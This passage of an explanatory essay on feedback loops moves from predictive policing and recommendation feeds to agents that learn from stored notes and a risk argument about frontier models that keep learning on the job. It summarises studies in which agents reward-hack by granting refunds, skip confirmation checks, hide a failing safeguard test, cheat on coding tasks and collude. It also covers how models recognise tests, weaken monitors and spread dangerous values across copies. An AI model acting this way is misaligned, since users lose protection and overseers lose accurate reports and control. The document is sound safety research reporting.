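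Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that drug crime was useful because health surveys offer an independent check on it, and that the feedback loop doesn't depend on where drug users actually are. A more serious limitation is that no real patrols followed these forecasts, because Oakland turned the software down. The Markup (2021) noted that few independent studies of such software had been done because the companies had not released their raw data.

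The best evidence from real patrols comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, described in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom had founded PredPol. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed maps drawn by human analysts. This counts against the claim that the algorithm made policing more biased than before. It is little help in judging whether the earlier policing was fair, because the analysts also worked from police records.

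Police forces gave up PredPol partly because they doubted its usefulness. Motherboard reported that two Californian departments, Milpitas and Richmond, had ended their contracts, and that police in the area questioned whether predicting a crime helps to prevent it. In 2020, Los Angeles dropped the software and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, but it still allows forecasts about places, such as those PredPol sold.

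Newer tools pick out people instead of streets. Laperruque (2026) reports in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search number-plate camera records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags the cars for officers to stop. A 404 Media investigation quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page found that the agency also analyses Americans' financial activity. If the agency trains such software on the results of its stops, it will have the same problem as the lender, because it will have no results for the cars that officers don't stop.

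### How a feed learns within minutes

Lum and Isaac also mention Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many thought this happened because Google had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who weren't ill, and then counted those searches as signs of flu. Recommendation feeds, which choose the next post or video for billions of people, constantly use data influenced by their own suggestions.

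ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published the design of one such system in *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). *Monolith* explains that the system has to learn quickly because a person's interests can shift within minutes, while language and images change slowly. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item, and a shared neural network uses these to predict what the user will do.

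1. The software logs each action, such as a click or a like, and pairs it with a record of what the model knew when it showed the item. The pair is a training example.
2. A training machine uses the example to adjust its own copy of the model.
3. Every minute or so, that machine sends the embeddings that have changed to the machines that serve users. If 100,000 have changed, this takes about 400 megabytes, a tiny part of a model that occupies several terabytes.
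4. Once a day, when traffic is low, it also sends the weights of the shared network, which change more slowly.

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested different intervals between model updates on a public set of advertising data. They measured how often the model ranked an advert that someone had clicked above one that nobody had. A model that stopped learning scored about 79.4%, one updated every five hours scored 79.66%, and one updated every half hour scored 79.80%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuing to learn during use raised the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The commercial case for constant learning is strong, but these figures only measure how well the model predicts clicks. Liu, Zou and colleagues describe no human review of the updates. ByteDance saves a copy of the model each day in case a machine fails.

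A recommendation feed avoids the basic mistake of the urn model of predictive policing, in which a patrol that finds nothing leaves the urn unchanged. When a user scrolls past a video, the feed's model counts this against the video. It therefore learns the rate of clicks per showing, and a video does not look popular merely because the feed showed it often. But the feed learns little about videos it rarely shows. Monolith doesn't create an embedding for an item until it has appeared a minimum number of times. Liu, Zou and colleagues argue that this does not reduce accuracy, but an accuracy score based on what people saw would not account for a video they would have loved but were never shown.

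Feeds can be wrong about their users for this reason. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found in a field experiment that forcing a recommender to take in fresh data let it correct such errors. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found in simulations with real consumption data that each person's consumption became less varied over repeated cycles of recommendation and retraining, with every type of recommender tested.

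### What ranking does to what people see and think

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on a platform's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks.

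News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% of those in the algorithmic feed. Posts from political activists were about a quarter more common in the algorithmic feed, and conservative posts were about a fifth more common.

People who had used the chronological feed and switched to the algorithm became more engaged. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These shifts are modest and were measured in about 1,200 people. Hostility between supporters of the two parties (affective polarisation) did not change.

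Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram had found the same, and many readers took it as evidence that feeds don't influence opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may still have an influence after it is turned off, because people continue to follow the accounts they added while using it. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. However, the two groups had chosen different settings before the experiment and may have differed in other ways that the researchers could not measure.

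Other researchers have reranked feeds themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, using 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted things like constructive posts or reliable news.

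Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by about 20 seconds a day on Facebook and rose by about as much on X, so a company can make its feed less divisive without necessarily losing its audience. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might see a larger effect.

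Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) steered recommendations towards one-sided content in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube, and found little change in people's views (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result cannot rule out effects that build up over months.

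### Whether users' own choices explain the outcome

Defenders of the platforms can argue that feeds give people what they want. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports a study finding that someone who blindly followed YouTube's recommendations would probably see less radical content than users typically choose. In a September 2026 YouGov survey, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans as a whole preferred chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. This difference is consistent with the platforms' defense, since people who like the algorithm may use social media more, but heavy use may also lead people to prefer it.

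Users' choices cannot be the whole explanation on X, because Gauthier and colleagues assigned the feeds at random. Participants chose which accounts to follow, but they chose from what the algorithm showed them. People also don't always want more of what they click. *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026) reports on a study of 715 American users, which found that X's algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger and that replies in particular make these posts more visible. Someone who replies to object therefore still helps the post spread.

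These experiments show that ranking matters, but not that continual learning does, because a locked algorithm that favoured angry posts could have produced the same results. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to showing that continual learning matters. In its controlled experiment, a ranking that rewarded engagement and adapted to its audience increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. However, the experiment used an artificial setting rather than a feed with years of data about each user.

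A platform could distinguish between the two explanations by showing similar new users different, randomly chosen first videos. Their feeds should become alike within weeks if their tastes determine the outcome, but stay different if the loop does, as with cities that have equal crime but started from different records. A platform could also stop the learning for a random group of users and compare what they and other users see and think after six months. ByteDance compared a model that learned in use with one that did not in a live test, but reported only prediction accuracy. In policing, a force could send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they find per hour with the forecasts.

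Tests on individual users would still miss an effect on the people who write posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these people learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone, including users with a chronological feed. Measuring that would require changing the ranking for a whole community or country. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, existing users' opinions may barely move after such a change, and the people to study will be those who join afterwards.

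## Language-model agents that learn from stored experience

A recommendation feed learns by changing its weights. An agent built on a language model can also learn with its weights frozen, by writing notes about its work and reading them before later tasks. These notes have a gap like the lender's, because they record how the agent got things done but usually contain little about when it should have stopped. Experiments since 2025 have found that such notes can make agents less safe even when they come only from harmless tasks.

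### How a model with frozen weights learns

Consider an agent that answers complaints for an online shop.

1. The agent deals with a complaint about a lost parcel by giving a refund, and the customer leaves a five-star rating.
2. A language model distils the episode into a short lesson, such as "a quick refund makes customers happy".
3. The software stores the lesson in a file or database outside the model.
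4. When another customer writes, the software searches the store for the entries most relevant to the new message.
5. It adds those entries to the model's input, and the model acts on the combined text.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the last two steps as

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M is the store, and M(x) is the handful of entries that the search returns for x. The square brackets join the task and the entries into one input, which the model π turns into an action y. The model does not change between the first day and the hundredth, so if the agent handles the same complaint differently, either M(x) has changed or the difference comes from the randomness in any language model's answers.

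The lesson about refunds is sound when a parcel is lost but bad when a customer has received the goods and wants a refund as well. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, concludes that this pattern is general. A stored lesson can start out harmless and become unsafe when the agent applies it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original situation justified.

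### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in changes to the agent's memory, model, tools and workflow.

In their best-known experiment, a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of real software bugs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. With the strategies in its input, it refused only 54.4% and attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced what was requested, so its willingness to attempt harmful tasks grew more than its success at them. This is a large effect from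 notes about fixing bugs, but it comes from one agent and one model.

The service agent that gives unwanted refunds comes from a simulation of 100 conversations with customers. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten fixed queries after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, from which it drew the rule that refunds bring high ratings. An agent with such a rule may offer refunds to customers who only want to know where their parcel is. This is reward hacking without any training, since the rating was meant to measure good service and the agent found an easier way to get a high one.

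To compare models, the researchers wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions with their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. In one medical case, the agent had earned good ratings by reassuring people, so it told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. When the researchers removed the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer, which is strong evidence that the histories caused the behaviour. The results give little indication of how often it would happen in practice, because the researchers had built each history so that the wrong action looked successful.

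Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, also used ready-made memories, mixing correct entries with misleading ones, and tested nine models over three rounds. On questions about subjects like health and money, the models gave misled answers about 76% of the time in the first round and 75% in the third. Adding simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution raised the third-round figure to about 86%. In these question-and-answer tests the damage did not build up by itself, and the users' ratings made it worse. (On tasks with tools, the rate rose over the three rounds with or without such users.)

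Shao and colleagues' other three routes produced these results:

- **Model.** Some agents retrain their own weights on tasks they have invented, without any feedback from live users. Safety scores fell for every such model tested, gradually rather than suddenly. One agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.
- **Tools.** An agent wrote a small program for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then met a similar task in which a security flaw in that program could do damage. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The test had no comparison group that wrote a new program each time, so some of this may be ordinary careless coding. When agents fetched software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, even the best model rejected only 7.3% of it.
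- **Workflow.** An optimiser rearranged a coding agent's steps to get better scores on programming problems. The winning arrangement wrote three answers and chose the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request can also be the most dangerous.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

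Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmless experience alone can weaken an agent's safeguards. Seven models completed ordinary tasks on imitation websites or in a simulated household, and stored what they had learned. The researchers then gave them harmful requests. The table shows how often the models carried out the 100 harmful tasks in BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | Before learning | After learning | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
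|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 6 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 13 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 14 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 13 | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 73% | 11 | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 76% | 14 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 12 | 18% |

The last two columns can give very different impressions. Claude and GPT-4o have the same relative rise, but Claude carried out six more harmful tasks and GPT-4o thirteen. A difference of six in a hundred could easily be chance. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the rate rose for all seven models on all three tests that Zhao and colleagues used. On the largest test, which had 657 web tasks, the rises were only 1.8 to 6.7 percentage points.

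Retrieved lessons also make the input longer, and long inputs can degrade a language model's performance regardless of content. To test whether length explained the effect, the researchers removed the lessons and padded the agent's standing instructions to the same length. In this experiment, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without memory, 51% with it and 38% with the padded instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 48%, 64% and 49%. So the content of the lessons matters, and length alone has very little effect. The control is good but imperfect, because the padding included extra clarifications and constraints that may have made the models more careful. In the household test, padding lowered Claude's rate from 30.1% to 26.8%. Padding with irrelevant text would have been a cleaner comparison.

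Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to *execution bias*. Notes from completed tasks describe how to act, so an agent that reads them becomes more inclined to act, even when it should refuse. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, as this explanation predicts. People also reviewed cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and traced most of them to instructions for carrying out actions. For example, a harmless lesson about lighting a stove might lead an agent to help when someone asks it to start a fire.

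But in the household test, between 18% and 39% of these cases had a different cause. The agent had learned from the notes how to format its output correctly, so it could finish tasks it had previously failed. Before learning, it was safe in those cases only because it couldn't complete the tasks. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in ability, which would result from any method that makes a poorly protected agent more capable. GPT-4o also judged whether each response, including its own, was unsafe, although its judgments correlated strongly with those of people.

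Real users also send some harmful requests, and the agent seems to learn to comply or refuse depending on which response it stores. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-4o store successful attempts at harmful tasks, it became steadily less safe. Storing its refusals largely prevented this, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse those as well.

Gathering more harmless experience did not reverse the decline in safety. In the household test, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose early for all seven models and then stayed above its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps on web tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate kept rising slowly, from about 52% to just over 55%.

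### How deviant strategies spread between agents

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe a point at which an agent stops behaving as it was trained to and starts doing whatever has recently worked. After that point the change reinforces itself, because each success with the new behaviour gives the agent another reason to repeat it.

They first studied single agents solving mathematics problems. Reasoning unaided deducted 0.2 from an agent's reward and using a coding tool deducted 0.7, while a correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool's extra deduction of 0.5 is worthwhile on a hard problem if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 5.0), but on an easy problem it must raise the chance by more than about 42 points (0.5 ÷ 1.2). Skipping the tool on easy problems is therefore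 sensible, but carrying that habit over to hard ones is a mistake.

The agents made this mistake. One small model had received extra training to use the tool where appropriate. After five rounds of easy problems, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%. Without the extra training, the same model's accuracy fell much less, from 55% to 50%.

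In another experiment, eight agents decided in each round whether to collude. If enough of them did, every colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, every colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore has a positive expected return if an agent thinks the chance of reaching the threshold is above 50%:

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1 when p > 0.5

All eight agents could see what the others had done and earned. With a threshold of four, one visible success was enough to change their expectations. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, although their training had discouraged collusion. Across the runs at this threshold, Han and colleagues tried two training methods. One cut collusion from 76.8% to 57.1% and the other cut it to 35.7%, but collusion rose again as the rounds went on.

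When collusion needed six or eight participants to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion fell almost to zero. Shared experience can thus suppress a deviant strategy or spread it, depending on the first few rounds. In a bargaining game, agents trained to keep to their assigned side did so through all six rounds, while untrained agents drifted from theirs.

These experiments used small models in short games that rewarded breaking the rule. The results show that incentives can override a model's training, but not how often deployed agents face such incentives. If far more capable agents shared a memory, they could adopt one another's goals as well as tactics through the same kind of imitation.

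### Tests on the models of 2026

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and newer ones might use their notes more sensibly. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and several versions of Claude, and let them write their own notes instead of supplying invented ones.

In one experiment, an agent did a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user for confirmation. The user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent made a note of it. The researchers then gave a fresh copy of the agent the note and a much more serious task, such as changing a payment system. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending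 on the type of task.

In an evaluation of 599 notes, 93% were rated as broader than the user's original instruction. In one note, the agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Agents that received the full transcript of the chore usually behaved better than those that received a note, though still worse than those with no memory. Some of the harm therefore comes from condensing an episode into a rule, and some from applying a record too widely.

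Another experiment more clearly separates the effect of stored experience from the effect of condensing it. Agents spent ten sessions updating outdated tests for programs that worked correctly. They were then given a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers an administrator's rights. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the fault. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 3% of cases without memory, in 1% with transcripts of the earlier sessions and in 82% with its own notes, so nearly all the damage came from condensing the experience.

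Greater ability only partly protected models from the harmful effects of stored notes. On coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the test-repair sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, rose by only four points, and the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the experiment, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. Fable 5's result is the clearest case of a recent model whose behaviour did not worsen, but it applies to one kind of task. When Fable 5 had notes from a user who had suffered from careless feedback and wanted stricter criticism, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

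Liang and colleagues designed their serious tasks to bring out harm and loaded the notes into every session. A product that retrieves only relevant notes might often leave out a remark about an old to-do file. The percentages show how the notes can affect an agent that reads them in the wrong place, not how often users would encounter the problem.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants built on GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks. In the final set of tests, 43.9% of the learning agents' attempts were unsafe, compared with none for identical agents that did not learn. But the researchers had searched for tests on which the learning agent failed and the other did not, so the zero is largely a result of that search. Across all the candidate tests, the learning agents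 failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others in 833 (24%). That difference of eight percentage points is a more believable estimate, though perhaps still too high, since the researchers were looking for failures of this kind. Learning also raised the share of tasks completed in the final set from 35.7% to 47.2%. Kimi K2.5, one of the models tested, also judged the results.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied *skills*, written procedures that an agent can save and reuse. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts and the agent repeats the leak. Fifteen of the 21 combinations of agent and learning method carried harm of this kind into a new session. When the researchers replaced the malicious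 tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, which at first seems to contradict the finding that harmless experience is enough to cause harm.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues sent agents harmful requests after harmless experience and found that they refused fewer of them. Mao and colleagues sent only harmless requests in the new session and counted how often the agent did damage. Harmless practice seems to make an agent easier to misuse, but rarely makes it dangerous to someone with an ordinary request. The 1.5% figure is not quite settled, however, because a separate experiment by Mao and colleagues, on two of the combinations, found harm in 16% of the final tasks before the agents had met any malicious tasks.

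### Attempts to repair the damage

Several groups have tested ways to reduce the harm. The figures in different rows come from different tests, so they are not comparable.

| Measure | Tested by | What was counted | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules | Shao and colleagues | Successful attacks on a coding agent | 20.6% | 13.1% |
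| Letting the agent search the web and correct its memories | Xie and colleagues | Misled answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, first round | 67% | 19% |
| Checking skills when the agent writes and retrieves them | Mao and colleagues | Harm during harmless tasks in a new session | 21.3% | 4.0% |
| Monitoring the agent's written reasoning | Das and colleagues | Harmful outputs among 192 by Kimi K2.5 | 79 | 23 |

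Adding a reminder to the prompt is easy, but it left the coding agent far from its original rate of 0.6%. Retraining did little better for agents that had changed their own weights. In Shao and colleagues' test, an extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. Prompting helped most against malicious software from the internet, where an explicit instruction to check for danger raised the best model's rejection rate from 7.3% to 69%, though the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious software.

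The checks on skills worked well, but they reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed in the new session from 53.3% to 40.7%. Mao and colleagues then tried a gentler version, which accepts a repaired skill only if the agent can still do its normal work with it. Harm was 5.3%, and the agent completed 52% of its tasks. When they gave the system no information about safety and judged skills only by usefulness, harm still fell to 8%, and the agent completed 72% of its tasks. This suggests that many of the dangerous skills also worked poorly, so a company interested only in performance would have a reason to remove them.

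Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only if the danger shows up there. Das and colleagues' monitor caught about 90% of harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. One assistant had written itself a tool that made hiding private details optional instead of automatic, and a flaw like that can cause harm even when the reasoning shows no sign of it. The monitor also stopped 11 of 113 safe outputs. Outsiders cannot use it on every model because some companies hide the reasoning, which is why Das and colleagues left Grok 4.3 out of this part of the study.

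Deleting a bad note may not be enough, because by the time someone finds the note about refunds, the agent may have copied its advice into a skill, a workflow rule or another agent's memory. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on blocking bad entries but very little on removing what the agent had derived from them, or on checking whether the behaviour returns once the agent starts learning again.

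## Frontier models that would learn on the job: the argument for a catastrophic risk

The agents that learned from stored notes mostly had frozen weights, and their mistakes led to a refund or a broken test. But some researchers argue that a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, could acquire new goals while it works and do catastrophic damage before anyone notices. The argument has four premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

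### Which leading models learn from use

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) found that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026) still described language models as largely static because of catastrophic forgetting. No leading company appears to have announced a frontier model that learns from everyday use since then. Cursor's Composer, which is retrained every few hours, comes closest, but it is specialized for code.

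Lasting memory is now common. ChatGPT has been able to save facts on request since April 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a version in June 2026 that reviews a user's past chats in the background and saves what seems worth keeping. It also updates old entries, so a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of what it has saved. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a similar process for agents that businesses run. The process reviews finished sessions on a schedule, looks for repeated mistakes and useful routines, and can pool lessons from many agents. The customer decides whether changes to the memory take effect automatically or wait for a person's approval.

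Google has published two designs for models whose weights change in use, Transformer reports. In Titans, a small memory module updates itself when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning gives a model fast layers that change at once and slow layers that protect older knowledge. The models used to test Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made a model forget a little less. Start-ups are also working on continual learning. The founders of Engram imagine that everyone will have a model that is always training, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich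 Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### Companies have strong reasons to build such models

The argument starts with a commercial incentive, because a model that learned in use would become more valuable to its owner every month. Engram's co-founder Dan Biderman complained in a press release on Venture Capital Access Online that how a company uses its AI currently "has almost no effect" on how good the AI gets. Investors are funding attempts to change this. Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, reports on one start-up, whose web page *The plural of intelligence* advertises AI that "learns on the job" from every task, failure and correction. The incentive evidently also attracts people who know the risk. The computer scientist Yejin Choi co-wrote Noeri's statement of its vision after warning at Davos in January that if models keep learning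 after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

Companies could get much of the benefit of learning on the job while limiting how much a model changes. They could store lessons as text, restrict how far the weights can move, or reset the model to its tested version every night. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public any agent whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable, especially if readable notes are good enough for most office work.

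Competition could wear down this restraint. Once the methods are widely known, someone will probably release an open model without the limits, and if it does better work, the large companies will feel pressure to follow. Some tasks may also be beyond a model that only takes notes. Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, is thinking of AI that invents whole new fields of science, and then further fields that build on those. He argues that no model could do this with centuries of new ideas held only in its input. (He doubts that language models could do it even with changing weights.)

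A company could also let its own staff use a model that keeps learning without limits, and sell customers only tested snapshots of it. But the model that kept changing would be working on the company's own research, where outsiders are least likely to spot a problem.

The commercial pressure is therefore well documented, but the step from there to frontier models with unbounded weight updates is a forecast.

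### Why test results go out of date

The next premise is that a safety test applies only to the version that testers examined. The Oxford Martin article returns to CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant. Before release, testers confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware. After release, some users object that they are security professionals who need the malware for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot's weights change according to what satisfies users, thousands of these conversations teach it to comply, even though nobody has attacked it.

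The reward makes this worse. Suppose that 97 of every 100 people who insist are honest and three are criminals. Training on satisfaction rewards CodeBot for helping all 100, because the criminals are satisfied too and their victims never rate the conversation.

CodeBot's abilities can also drift. It may learn how to exploit software flaws from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It may also learn to recognize the formal style of test questions and respond to them more cautiously than to everyday ones, in which case later tests would measure only how it behaves in tests. If a national safety institute had checked whether the model could help to build a biological weapon, its report would describe an earlier version of the model.

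This premise has the best experimental support. Stored notes alone made several agents less safe, and changing the weights can do far more damage. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a small chat model, Llama-2-7B, on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 harmless examples of each. Its safety score, an average of how well it refused harmful requests, told the truth and avoided bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. A second model's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2. Both models date from 2023, and the training used fixed examples instead of live users, so the drop may be a different size in a current frontier model.

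Change in a working product is harder to measure. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimated how fast one deployed agent drifted between updates. After about five weeks without a test, the firm could no longer have told whether the agent had changed as much as it did in its biggest update. The estimate rests on only fourteen batches of tests, and the true figure could be anywhere from one to 21 weeks.

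A company can propose to test more often. The Oxford Martin article raises the concern that a model might learn from the tests themselves, but a developer can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because if each customer's model learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users, as Wilf-Townsend points out. Testing before release can also miss problems, because an agent may behave differently once it has months of memories. A developer can invent a memory store of the right size, but it is much harder to invent one in which, say, a decision in March led to a quarrel in May and a new policy in July.

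The essay expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough where updates are bounded and stored as text. One reason for less optimism is that the notes that led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to skip most of its safety checks were short, readable text.

### Three ways in which a model's goals could change

A model that refuses less often is easier to misuse, but the argument for a catastrophic risk also depends on learning changing what the model itself works towards. The essay describes three ways this could happen.

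**Training on tasks that nobody selected for safety.** Once a model learns on the job, its developer no longer chooses what it trains on. People who work in sales or negotiation often become better at manipulating others, and a model that learned from successful sales might too. In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, a task that rewards concealment regardless of the study's purpose.

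What a model learns in one job can also affect its behaviour in others. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) compared models before and after narrow updates, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. When a model was trained on one subject or one new rule, only 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in the area the update was meant to affect. Changes in a model's answers do not show that its goals changed, but Betley and colleagues (2025), cited by Usama and Qadir, found that narrow training can also cause broad *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions on unrelated tasks. This route therefore has experimental support, though not yet from a frontier model at work.

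The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematisation* for a process in which an agent reflects on its values and comes to treat them as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views may decide that they all come down to welfare, and become a utilitarian. The result can be admirable, as when someone extends their concern to animals, or appalling, as when someone concludes that killing everybody would be a good way to end suffering.

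Several things could lead a model to reflect in this way. If it has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest, it will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. Developers sometimes encourage reflection, and Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that it hopes the model will endorse its values after careful thought. A model with lasting memory can carry its conclusions into the next task.

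This route is conjecture. The essay presents no experiment in which a model's values reorganise like this during use, and it acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about whether this would happen. An agent might keep questioning its methods and replacing its subgoals without ever questioning its main instructions.

If many copies of a model share a memory or receive the same weight updates, one copy's values can reach the others. Alex Mallen argues that dangerous values have an advantage in spreading this way. Suppose one copy in a thousand comes to care about having lasting influence. That copy has a reason to write notes that will shape the others, while the other 999 have no such reason to spread their own values.

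Something similar already happens through people. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text online that makes other chatbots adopt the same persona. A shared memory would remove the need for a human go-between, and tools like Anthropic's already provide such a memory by pooling lessons across agents. A strategy can spread from agent to agent, as it did among the eight agents that learned to collude by watching one another, but nobody has shown that a long-term goal can.

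The three routes could also combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a principle after reflecting on it, and pass it on to every other copy.

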